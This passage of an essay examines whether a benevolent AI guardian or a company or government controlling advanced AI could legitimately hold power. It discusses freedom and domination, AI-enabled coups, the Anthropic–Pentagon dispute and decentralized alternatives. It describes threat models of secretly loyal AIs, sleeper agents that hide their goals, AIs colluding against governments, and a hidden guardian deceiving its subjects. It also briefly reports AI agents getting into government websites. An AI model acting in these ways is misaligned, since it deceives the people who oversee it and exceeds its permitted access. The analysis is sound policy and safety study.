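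Luck argues that if Sparrow's argument succeeds, a similar one shows that nobody should want a perfectly good God to exist, even one who never intervenes, because such a God could overrule everyone and nobody could remove him. Many people who value freedom would reject that conclusion. Luck also cites the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need.

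The alien example shows that freedom from domination can be worth giving up. It is less helpful for deciding whether to build a guardian, because Luck stipulates that the AI judges correctly. Unlike a perfectly good God, a guardian is something people must decide whether to create, and it could have programming errors. Parents' power over their children normally ends when the children grow up, but a guardian's subjects would remain in the position of children. Luck recognizes that adults are not vulnerable in the way children are, and he is not confident that a friendly AI would be the right kind of ruler.

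The idea that results can matter more than status is hard to dismiss, because the dead have no freedom of either kind. If the only alternative to a guardian were extinction, a person could agree with all of Sparrow's premises and still choose the guardian. But this argument would equally justify a human despot who produced the same results. Anyone who accepts it for a machine but not for a human must be making an engineering prediction that the machine would be more reliable.

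Finally, defenders can say that people already live under powers they do not control. Yudkowsky compared his AI to the natural rule that everyone ages and dies. Pettit's answer is that natural obstacles limit what people can do, but nature has no will. A guardian would make choices, so people would have a reason to please it that they do not have with nature.

States do make choices, and nobody alive today agreed to be born into one. Pettit argues that a state does not dominate people merely by existing, because the worldwide system of states grew out of countless separate actions and no one set it up or maintains it. A state does dominate its people when they do not control how it makes laws. This argument would not cover a guardian that somebody deliberately built and that kept itself in power. The comparison with states still has some force, because Fijians, for example, have no vote in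 the countries whose nuclear weapons could destroy them, and so would not be giving up complete independence by accepting a guardian. But the same reasoning would excuse any human conqueror, since his victims were never perfectly free either.

### Four test cases

**A guardian that never intervenes.** Suppose a guardian would stop a murderer, but nobody ever attempts a murder. Berlin would say that it has still removed an option, even though nobody tries to use it, but few people would miss this one. Now suppose the guardian could intervene but would not do so whatever anyone did. Berlin would find no interference here. Pettit would still call the guardian a "standby" controller, because people get their way only while it remains unwilling to act. However, a guardian that would never act protects nobody, so any guardian worth building must remove at least a few options.

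Pettit's practical test for whether people are free is whether they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. People ruled by a guardian they didn't know about would pass this test with one another, and they would never flatter the guardian or worry about it. If domination is bad mainly because it makes people servile and anxious, a secret master is better than a known one. But Pettit asks whether people have good reason to be afraid, regardless of whether they feel afraid, and these people might have a reason they don't know about.

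HuffPost's *Liberty, Security, and Fear* describes a free person as someone "whose actions are not constrained by an external power hidden from himself." That seems right, because people can't object to a decision they don't know anyone made. A hidden guardian would also have to deceive them. If it secretly made every attempt to build a certain weapon fail, scientists would conclude that the weapon was impossible. Pettit counts misleading people about their options as hindering their choices, and he thinks it also counts under Berlin's theory. The guardian's subjects would therefore be less free on both views, even if they were happier.

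**A guardian that everyone agreed to** In Pettit's example, Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return them only on 24 hours' notice, however much she begs. Bob can refuse her tonight, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions and she can get the keys back tomorrow. If she had given him the keys forever, she would have consented to his power but would have no control over it. Pettit holds that even a hindrance people welcome reduces their freedom.

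Consent still matters, and it would answer Hanson's complaint that building such an AI is an act of war against those who object. But eight billion people are unlikely to agree unanimously, and a majority vote might leave billions under a guardian they had rejected. If the vote took place during a catastrophe, even supporters might feel they had no choice. Regular renewal of consent, enforced by something like locks on the guardian's chips, would be much better than a single vote.

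People born under the guardian would be ruled by a machine that their ancestors chose. Defenders can point out that everyone inherits laws. Pettit answers that people must be able to amend the framework they live under, though he would make some changes difficult so that no group could take away another's rights. He also thinks citizens should be able to overthrow a corrupt system by means outside its rules, if they have general support. A guardian with a decisive monopoly would make such an overthrow impossible.

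An end date would help only those born after it. If a generation is 25 years, a 200-year term would cover about eight generations, and only the adults alive at the beginning would have had any say. Every later generation might be glad to have the guardian, but their approval would be weak evidence in its favor because they would have grown up under it and perhaps learned their history from it.

### Whose liberty, and whose security?

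People often describe the choice of a guardian as balancing liberty against security. In *Torture, Terror, and Trade-Offs*, a book about American policy after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (2010) calls this a "treacherous logic." People apply it first to easy cases, such as taking off one's shoes at an airport, and before long they use it to justify imprisonment without trial.

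Waldron distinguishes between trading some of one's own liberty for safety and trading away other people's. When everyone has to wear a seat belt, each person loses a little liberty and gains some safety. But when airline staff remove some Muslim men from a flight because another passenger has seen them praying, the men lose liberty so that the passenger feels safer. After September 11 the American government detained thousands of young Arab and Muslim men, so most Americans gave up very little for whatever protection this provided. Some people lose their safety as well. In 2005 police in London shot dead Jean Charles de Menezes, an innocent Brazilian electrician whom they had mistaken for a terrorist.

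Any calculation that compares the expected losses from catastrophe and tyranny has a serious problem. It adds up gains and losses as though humanity were one person, who might sensibly accept some pain now to avoid more later. Waldron follows Robert Nozick and John Rawls, who disagreed about much else, in objecting that people are separate and each has only one life. Rights are meant to limit what a majority may demand of anyone for the benefit of others.

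Bostrom's freedom tag would burden some people more than others, even though everybody would wear one, like a seat belt. Officers would question people with unusual habits far more often than others, and an innocent person who was jailed would lose their liberty for everyone else's safety. The people alive when the system began might get most of the protection, while later generations bore most of the risk that it would become a tyranny. A guardian that prevented human extinction would be closer to fair, because everyone it restricted would also have been in danger without it.

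Waldron also asks whether the promised security is real. His 2007 article in The New York Review of Books discusses a book by the lawyers David Cole and Jules Lobel, who examined the Justice Department's list of successes against terrorism. The department reported charging 401 people with "terrorism-related" offenses. Cole and Lobel found that many of the charges were for ordinary immigration offenses or false statements on official forms. They argued that government abuses had made the country less safe by alienating the communities and allies whose help it needed.

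Claims about whether security measures prevent attacks are hard to prove or disprove. Waldron notes that there had been no successful terrorist attack on American soil since 2001, apart from the anthrax letters that autumn. The government took this as proof that its methods worked, but it might also have meant that the threat was smaller than people feared. The lack of attacks was also a problem for Cole and Lobel, who thought those methods made an attack more likely. A guardian would create the same uncertainty on a larger scale. After a century without a catastrophe, its supporters would give it the credit, while its critics would say that there had never been a technology dangerous enough to cause one.

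Secrecy makes the question harder. In *Who Holds the Balance?*, Sagar (2009) imagines a government that imposes a curfew, saying that a neighbor is about to invade. Citizens ask for the evidence, and officials reply that publishing it would help the enemy. The officials who want the extra power therefore control the information others need to judge whether it is necessary. A guardian that hid the designs of dangerous weapons would have a strong reason for secrecy, but the public could not tell whether it was using that reason honestly.

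The image of balance also suggests that more of either security or liberty must mean less of the other. The legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend roughly this view, arguing that advanced democracies rarely miss a chance to increase security without reducing liberty. Macdonald's *The Unbalanced Imagery of Anti-Terrorism Policy* (2009) gives examples of missed chances. As many as nine million shipping containers entered the United States in 2004, and inspectors did not look inside 95 percent of them. Checking more would have made people safer without restricting anyone's civil liberties.

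Governments also restrict liberty without gaining security. After 2001, British law allowed the indefinite detention of foreigners suspected of terrorism, but not of British suspects. In 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that this breached human rights law. It reasoned that if the country could cope with dangerous British suspects without detaining them indefinitely, it could do the same with foreign ones.

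None of this shows that liberty should always take priority over security. Waldron accepts that a very great increase in danger may justify rethinking some rights, though he would never trade away others, such as the right not to be tortured. A technology that let anyone destroy a city would surely be such an increase. In *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, Waldron (2009) also considers whether people need security before they can enjoy any rights. If they do, the case for protection is much stronger. But people would also need security against the guardian, and nobody else could provide it if the guardian held a decisive monopoly.

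## A government or a company in control of advanced AI

Nobody has a decisive monopoly on AI yet. Cotra (2026) notes in *Could a company overpower nations?* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for the last couple of years. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. But some researchers think AI could soon let a handful of people overrule everyone else. They disagree about whether those people would run a government or a company.

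### Coups without soldiers

AI that replaced soldiers and officials could help someone seize power as well as keep it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that once AI is better than the top human experts, one person might stage a coup even in an established democracy.

A head of state could do this fairly openly. In one of Forethought's examples, an army facing a dangerous rival hurries to replace its soldiers with robots. The makers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow illegal orders.

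A company's chief executive would have to be more secretive than a government. He could replace his engineers with AIs that obeyed him and have those AIs make the next ones secretly loyal to him. Each generation would pass this loyalty on to the next, and eventually the army would buy one of these AIs. The army would test it first, but its testers might know much less about AI than the company did. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents," AIs that hide their goals until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations.

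The people in charge of a leading project could also keep its best AI for themselves. Forethought estimates that by 2030 a project might be able to run 1 to 10 billion AIs, if each were as efficient as a human brain. They would work about five times as many hours as people, so they could do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. If each AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Forethought assumes, the project could still run enough of them to do the work of 50 to 500 million people. Such a workforce could design weapons or hack an army's existing robots, and it would include nobody who might warn the public.

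*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025) compares this danger with an AI takeover. In both cases a superhuman AI seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the people who control it. Making AI obedient therefore prevents an AI takeover but may make the danger of a coup worse. Davidson and colleagues think that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI.

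A small group might also gain control without a coup. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, the Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most money wins. Voters accept this because they are getting rich. Meanwhile a few oligarchs decide the country's foreign policy and investments, and influence what people believe. This would be harder to resist than a coup, because there might never be a moment when anyone could see that democracy had ended.

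### An estimate of 23 percent

In November 2026, Forethought's newsletter published *Paths to extreme power concentration*, in which the LessWrong user nonplus (2026) tries to estimate the probabilities of these routes. The paper puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and that people solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

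In most of these outcomes, a country's leader is among those who take control. Two routes contribute more than any others. In one, an autocratic country gets ahead of democratic ones in AI, and in the other, the elected leader of a democracy joins forces with a top AI company. Routes that involve only company leaders add up to about 8 percent.

It makes sense that heads of government account for most of the risk, because they already command armies and police. An autocrat is also less constrained at home by courts and rival parties, so his main difficulty is getting ahead of other countries. In a democracy, a president and a company could work together, with the company supplying the AI and the president stopping the government from interfering.

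According to nonplus, the figures mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a forecast into steps makes it easier to criticize, but it can also magnify small disagreements. For example, if a route has four steps and each has a 50 percent chance of happening if the earlier ones did, the whole route has a chance of about 6 percent. Someone who puts each step at 60 percent gets 13 percent, and someone who puts each at 40 percent gets less than 3.

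For a reader who thinks there is only a 50 percent chance that both assumptions will hold, the futures in which they do hold contribute about 11.5 percentage points of risk. In the other futures, superintelligence may never arrive, or AI may escape everyone's control.

The estimate is about seventy times the 0.3 percent that 80,000 Hours gave for lasting totalitarianism in the next century. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure includes a 75 percent chance that technology never makes such a regime possible, while nonplus assumes superintelligence. Control by 25 people might also be too mild to count as totalitarian. But 80,000 Hours gave an attempt only a 5 percent chance of success, so its estimate could not exceed 5 percent even if the technology existed and someone was certain to try. The two estimates therefore seem to reflect different views of how well everyone else could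 resist, and there is no past case of superintelligence to settle the question.

### Could a company do it alone?

According to nonplus, company leaders account for a fairly small share of the risk because their own government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* gives the same reason. The government starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force or threaten to.

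Cotra thinks a company might move too fast for this. As in Bostrom's example of the two projects, a lead of a few months could be decisive once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead of another when its AI makes its research ten times as fast. By the time the second company reaches the same point, the first has made as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old speed. The leader's AI may then be so far ahead that no other AI can defend against it.

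If the company sold this AI, the police and the army might come to depend on it completely. Using Anthropic's AI as an example, Cotra writes that people might have to rely "entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude." If the AI was really loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would be like that of a country run by foreign double agents. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

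The disagreement is mostly about how quickly AI will improve and how much officials will notice. Building weapons takes factories and materials as well as ideas, which would give a government some warning. A company could be harder to stop if the army had already bought its AI, because officials would have chosen to let it in. One of Cotra's readers thought it much more likely that the government would partly or fully nationalize the companies and then decide what the AI should value. That would prevent a company from ruling but give the president the same power. AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* still calls it "all-too-plausible" that a chief executive could become the world's effective dictator.

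Cotra suggests requiring companies to sell any AI they use internally and to train their AI to obey the law rather than the company. An outside body would need to check that companies followed both rules.

If a company sold every model it used internally, it would not have exclusive access to any of them, but terrorists might gain dangerous abilities. If the company removed those abilities from the version it sold, it would again have exclusive access to them. The rule about obeying the law avoids this problem, but it leaves open whether the law is a strict enough limit, which was at the center of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in 2026.

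### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans."

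Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws the following account from a court opinion. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until the 27th to agree. Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a "significant supply chain risk," and three days later the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The determination also stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

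The Pentagon still had a supplier of advanced AI after Anthropic's refusal, because OpenAI had meanwhile made its own agreement with the department. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate legal powers. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for the company on one of these powers. She found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government's position in the negotiations, and was not based on a credible threat, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. This violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. But Guariglia (2026) points out in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that she left open whether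 a company's choices about how others may use its technology are protected speech. Her ruling therefore may not protect a company that refuses to take part in the government's plans without publicly criticizing them.

A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports the majority's reasoning. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed the Pentagon to use Claude in a military operation already under way. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. It wrote that "it is the President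 and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

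The majority had a reasonable concern. An army can't depend on a tool that may refuse an order in the middle of an operation, and nobody elected Anthropic to decide what the army may do. If a company could overrule the government on military matters whenever it liked, it would already have some of the power that Cotra fears.

But the restrictions that worried the court are also one of the main safeguards Forethought recommends. It wants companies to put rules against helping with coups in their government contracts and to build those rules into the AI itself. Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards while seizing power, but it lists technically enforced terms of service among those that no leader can remove alone. The ruling suggests that the government can get around this safeguard by excluding the company and buying from another supplier. The safeguard would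 be much stronger if every supplier insisted on it.

The dispute also shows a weakness in training AI to obey only the law. Such an AI would help with any legal surveillance, and a government with enough support in the legislature could legalize more of it. Adding the company's own limits would fix this, but only by giving the company more say. Even Anthropic's rule on mass surveillance protected only Americans, so people in other countries would need some other protection from an American monopoly.

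So far the company and the state have checked each other to some extent. Anthropic kept its prohibitions and lost the business, the Pentagon got its AI elsewhere, and one court ruled against the government. No one in this dispute had to stop a leader who had exclusive control of a decisive technology. If the Pentagon had depended on AI that only Anthropic could supply, the government would have had to give in or take over the company.

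### Permission to release a model

The government has also begun to influence which AI models the public can use. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their release. The order said it did not require a license. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and the company could not restore them until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October 2026 article in Lawfare, argues that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

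Under an ordinary licensing system, companies know what they must do to get a license and how to appeal if they are refused. Under an informal one, a company has to guess what officials want and has a strong reason to stay on good terms with them. This is the kind of dependence that Pettit calls domination, even if officials use their power only against dangerous models. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders could not tell how it was using that power.

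The withdrawal supports nonplus's view that a government has the means to stop a company. It is weaker evidence that the government would notice in time, because Anthropic's models were already public and Cotra is worried about an AI that a company keeps to itself.

In other respects the government has left the companies to regulate themselves. On 29 September their executives and President Trump signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, complains that the commitment leaves audits to the companies' boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or punish anyone. A few days before the signing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had got into websites of the Commerce Department and of the agency that regulates the stock market.

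Together these arrangements give the president a good deal of influence over the companies but give the public little information about either. They might be good at stopping a chief executive who acts alone, but they would do much less to stop a president and a chief executive working together, which is one of the two largest routes in nonplus's estimate.

### One project or several

Some people propose replacing the competing companies with a single project run by one country or several. Drexler's leading force and CRN's nanotechnology program were earlier versions of this idea.

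The main argument for a single project is that it would not have to race. Cotra accepts that when companies are closely matched, each has less time to make sure its AI is under control. A project with no close rival could stop for six months to study a worrying result. A government would also have fewer laboratories to inspect and guard against spies. But a national project would end only the race at home. If the United States merged its companies and China had its own project, each country would still fear losing.

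An international project could end that race too, and it would be harder for one leader to capture, since officials from several countries would watch one another. But it would also leave fewer outsiders able to resist it. *AGI and World Government* points out that if one country were ahead, others might threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for making chips, until it gave them access to its AI. A group of governments would be less vulnerable to such threats because it would have more military power. Including more countries would make the project fairer but also bring it closer to a decisive monopoly.

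The main argument for having several projects is that each can help stop the others from seizing power. Forethought thinks the risk of a coup is significantly higher when there is only one leading project. It advises governments to avoid centralizing AI unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, and to protect any central project against coups from the start. It also wants armies to buy AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person directs enough military AI to seize power.

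With several projects, there are also several leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project's leader has a 4 percent chance of trying. If there is one project and an attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, the risk of a successful seizure is 2.4 percent. With five projects, the chance that at least one leader tries rises to about 18 percent. If the other four projects cut the chance that an attempt succeeds to 10 percent, the total risk falls slightly, to about 2 percent. Five projects are safer than one in this example only if the rivals cut the chance of success below 12 percent. If the race between them also added one percentage point to the risk of losing control of AI, the single project would be safer overall.

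The example assumes that the five projects are independent. But five American companies are subject to the same president, so they might do little to stop him. Their AIs might not check one another either. Cotra fears that the AIs running the American and Chinese armies could have similar hidden faults, because their makers would train them in broadly similar ways, and that the AIs might cooperate against both governments.

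A single project would be easier to defend if many people had to approve its decisions. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has an ending in which humans keep control, the government partly nationalizes AI, and a small committee oversees it. The AI Futures Project, which created the scenario, calls this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable" part of the ending. A committee of ten would be well below nonplus's threshold of 25 people.

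Forethought's advice to avoid centralizing without a strong reason seems right on the evidence so far. A government can merge several projects later if the race becomes too dangerous, but it may be unable to divide a single project that has become stronger than the government. Waiting is also risky, because a merger takes time and the race could lead to a disaster first.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

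Critics also suspect that AI companies talk about danger because it justifies their own power. In *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, Torres (2026) accuses them of deploying extremely dangerous technology without the people's consent, despite what they say about respecting democracy.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski (2026), a computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. But he thinks that the world is drifting, in the name of safety, toward letting a few private companies decide who may work on the most advanced AI and which research is allowed. Researchers can't look for faults in an AI if the company won't let them see how it works.

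The companies say that the danger is real and that they want to reduce it. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He concluded that companies must slow down so that safety work could keep up. rahulxyz (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, quotes this passage but does not believe it. Several of the same executives had signed a public warning about AI in 2023 but done almost nothing to slow down. After the new talk of pacing, their companies released models that seemed to beat previous records. rahulxyz therefore advises readers to ignore what the companies say about the risks.

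That goes too far, because a warning can be true even if the person giving it benefits from it. Konwinski believes in the dangers and still opposes the concentration of power. The companies' behavior is also hard to interpret. A chief executive who only wanted power would keep going, but so might one who sincerely wanted everyone to slow down, since stopping alone would give the lead to a rival.

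Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is some evidence that a company will give up money and government favor to keep a limit on the use of its AI. But Anthropic wrote that limit, and it applied to what a customer could do with the AI. A company's support for a law that restricted its own AI development and provided for independent inspectors would be better evidence. The White House commitment includes neither such a law nor independent inspectors.

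Forethought argues that even powerful people should want such restrictions. A chief executive or a president who hopes to control the most advanced AI can't be sure of winning, and a loser would be at the mercy of the winner. This argument is most persuasive while several contenders still have a chance, because a leader who was already far ahead would have much less reason to accept it.

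## Protection without a monopoly

Forethought's advice to keep several AI projects running belongs to an older line of thought that people can be safe while power stays in many hands. Its supporters have proposed free markets, cameras whose footage anyone can watch, technologies that help defenders more than attackers, and monitoring that reveals almost no private information. Supporters of each proposal have to explain what would happen if a few people could destroy a great deal.

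### Order without a planner

Years before he proposed the proactionary principle, More argued in *Order Without Orderers* (1991) that transhumanists should let "spontaneous order" limit their plans. He took the idea largely from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A spontaneous order is a pattern that nobody designed, such as a language, a market or the result of biological evolution. It arises because its members follow certain rules, which in a market are property rights, beginning with each person's ownership of himself.

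More's main argument is that a central planner could not learn what billions of people want and what they can do. Some would refuse to tell him, and others could not, because much skill is tacit, meaning people cannot put it into words. By the time officials publish economic statistics, the economy has changed. Prices make it unnecessary to collect this information. If frost ruins a coffee harvest, the price rises and people drink less coffee, even if they have never heard about the frost.

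More concluded that a government could not plan humanity's transformation, just as it could not plan an economy. He wanted to abolish the laws that restrict experiments with transformative technologies, leaving only a rule against interfering with other people's development. People would then try many paths and make discoveries that a single plan would miss. He did not reject all planning, since companies and people writing papers also plan. He left open whether a market needs a state to enforce its rules.

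The argument about knowledge is strong against an agency like CRN's, which would have to approve every product in the world, but weaker against one that forbids only a few things. An agency that blocked engineered plagues, for example, would not need to know how much coffee people want.

More's way of dealing with violence is also a poor fit for catastrophes. He relied mainly on restitution, in which wrongdoers repair the harm they did, but nobody can compensate a billion dead people. He also hoped that longer lives would make people more peaceful. People who expect to deal with one another for centuries do have a reason to cooperate, similar to the one in computer tournaments run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, where the program Tit for Tat did well by cooperating at first and then copying its opponent's last move. But that reason would not restrain someone who wants civilization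 to end, and nobody can retaliate against an attacker they cannot identify.

### Two cities full of cameras

In *The Transparent Society* (1998), the novelist David Brin accepts that surveillance will spread and asks who will control it. He imagines two cities with cameras on every street and hardly any muggings. In one, only the police can look through the cameras. In the other, anyone can, and citizens can also watch the police station, including the room where officers monitor the cameras. Some indoor places in the second city have no cameras.

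Unlike most libertarians, Brin thinks liberty depends on the state being accountable rather than weak, as Arnold Kling explained on Econlib. In a letter printed by the Libertarian Futurist Society (LFS, 2010), Brin asked how citizens could enforce privacy laws against a government they could not watch.

The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008) that this overlooks differences in power. In his example, a police officer who demands someone's identification can search databases for the name, start a police record or put the person on a watch list. Seeing the officer's identification in return gives the citizen no comparable power. Schneier therefore wants governments to be open and ordinary people to have privacy.

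He also describes a case that partly supports Brin. In 2005 a seventeen-year-old suspect in a New York shooting secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective denied under oath that the interrogation had taken place. After the defense produced the recording, prosecutors offered the suspect seven years in prison instead of fifteen, and the detective was charged with perjury.

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replied that powerful people would decide who counted as powerful, and would exempt themselves. He compared an open society to a restaurant, where diners rarely eavesdrop because others would notice. If paper screens separated the tables, people could listen through them without getting caught. He agreed that power is unequal, but said free societies had dealt with this by setting elites against one another, for example regulators against business leaders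 and unions against management.

That reply works only while the elites are still separate. The recording helped the suspect because prosecutors could charge a detective. If a ruler held a decisive monopoly, a camera in his office would let people see his crimes, but no court could punish him. Transparency would be more useful before anyone had such a monopoly, when outsiders might discover that a company was training its AI to be secretly loyal to the chief executive.

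Even then, someone would have to act on the discovery. In *Comments on David Brin's book The Transparent Society*, McCluskey points out that publicity does not stop much of the influence that money buys. American sugar producers give money to politicians who restrict sugar imports. The public can find this out, but each shopper loses too little to change their vote over it. A gradual concentration of power could survive publicity for the same reason.

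Brin's cameras would also miss a person making a virus in a private room. Opening every room to public view might catch him, but it would help stalkers and could teach viewers how to make the virus.

Brin has since applied the idea to AI. On his blog, Brin (2026) hopes that AIs will compete openly with one another under "just barely enough overmind" to supervise them. Techstrong TV's *The 50-Year Mistake* (2026), an interview about his book *AIlien Minds*, reports that he proposes giving every AI agent a unique digital license and using "white hat" AIs to fight harmful ones. Licenses could help people trace a crime to a particular agent, as license plates do with cars, but somebody has to issue them and catch unlicensed agents. The white hats would be little help if, as Cotra fears, AIs with similar training cooperated against people.

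### Making defense easier

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants to change which technologies people build. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) calls his approach "d/acc." The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for several words, including defensive, decentralized and democratic. He thinks free societies do best where defense is easy. His favorite example is Switzerland, which gives much of its power to its regions and has mountains that discourage invaders.

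| Area | Some of the technologies Buterin favors |
|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Satellite internet, and tools for living without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filters, ultraviolet lamps, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines that many places can make |
| Computers | Secure chips, safer operating systems and cryptographic proofs |
| Information | Fact-checks approved by people with different politics, and warnings about scams |

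Bostrom had already proposed speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. According to *Beyond Defensive Technology*, Buterin puts more emphasis on speeding up the protective ones.

Buterin rejects a monopoly because he sees too many plans that give a few people "extreme and opaque power" in the hope that they will use it wisely. He also doubts that the public would accept one. In nine online polls, he asked whether people would rather one group had advanced AI ten years before anyone else, or everyone waited ten years. The proposed monopolists were a company, a government and an international body. A majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven of the polls. But Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder are likely to distrust central authorities already.

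Buterin also opposes an unguided race. He doubts that many competing AIs would keep one another in check, as some opponents of a monopoly hope. His doubt comes partly from his experience with Ethereum, a network whose computers run several different programs. One of these, Prysm, once ran on more than 70 percent of the network, and its share fell below 45 percent only because people made a deliberate effort to spread the work. If AIs can improve themselves, the leader might pull ahead too fast for any such effort. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), an update a year later, adds that where attack is easy, the world faces either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who stays in power for good.

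For superintelligence itself, he suggests that people might keep control by merging with AI, first through devices that connect computers to the brain. This is the most speculative part of his plan, and it may not spread power widely. Michael Nielsen, a scientist who writes about technology, notes that he can in principle change his open-source web browser, but in practice he has to accept what its makers give him. People might depend even more on the makers of devices connected to their brains.

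Nielsen also finds it hard to say which technologies are defensive. Countries with nuclear weapons often describe them as defensive, and a country that has a vaccine can let its enemies die by withholding it. Defense also often pays badly. The companies that made Covid vaccines received only a small part of the value they created, so investors have too little reason to prepare for the next pandemic. In his update, Buterin proposes more public funding for such work, with many people sharing the decisions about who gets it.

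### Buterin's emergency brake

Buterin found one criticism of his first essay especially convincing: there may be no time to build all these defenses if superintelligence is only a few years away. His update therefore considers two ways to slow AI down.

The milder of Buterin's two proposals is legal liability, which would let victims sue the people who use, supply or develop a harmful AI. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A laboratory whose equipment could make a virus would then have a strong reason to secure it. Lawsuits have the same limit as More's restitution, because no company could pay for the end of civilization. They also do little to restrain armies, which Buterin considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

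If liability were not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Large AI chips would run only if they received new digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's chips and spare another's. Consumer computers would be exempt.

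As with the chip locks that Scher and colleagues suggested, any one of the three bodies could refuse to sign in order to win concessions. The pause would also be brief. Buterin expects that in five years a laptop will probably be able to do whatever a supercomputer can do today.

At the end of 2025, Vitalik Buterin published another essay, "Balance of power." ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* reports that its central concern is protecting society from concentrated power. According to Cryptonewz's *Vitalik Calls for Decentralized Future to Prevent Societal Collapse*, he wants governments to "mandate more diffusion" by requiring companies to share their technology. He also supports adversarial interoperability, which means making products that work with a company's existing ones without its permission.

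Like Cotra's proposal that companies sell the AI they use internally, this could give more people dangerous abilities. Buterin answers that defensive technology should be open to everyone and keep pace with attack. If defense falls behind, sharing makes the world more vulnerable.

### Cooperation among many powers

*Gaming the Future* (2022), the Foresight Institute book that proposed shields run by many parties, applies a similar idea to civilization as a whole. In it, Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller argue that civilization is already more intelligent than any of its members because people trade and share what they know. They want AIs to join this system as participants instead of ruling it. They judge a change to be good if everyone involved agrees to it, which normally means that each expects to gain.

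Much of the book is about how parties who do not trust each other can cooperate safely. One method is to write an agreement as a computer program that carries it out automatically. Another is to give each program only the permissions it needs. On many computers, a card game can read and delete all the user's files, although it only needs to display cards and save the score. If the game could do only those two things, a hacker who took it over could do little harm. The same rule could limit AIs. An AI that designs medicines would have no access to the machines that make them, and a different AI would check its designs.

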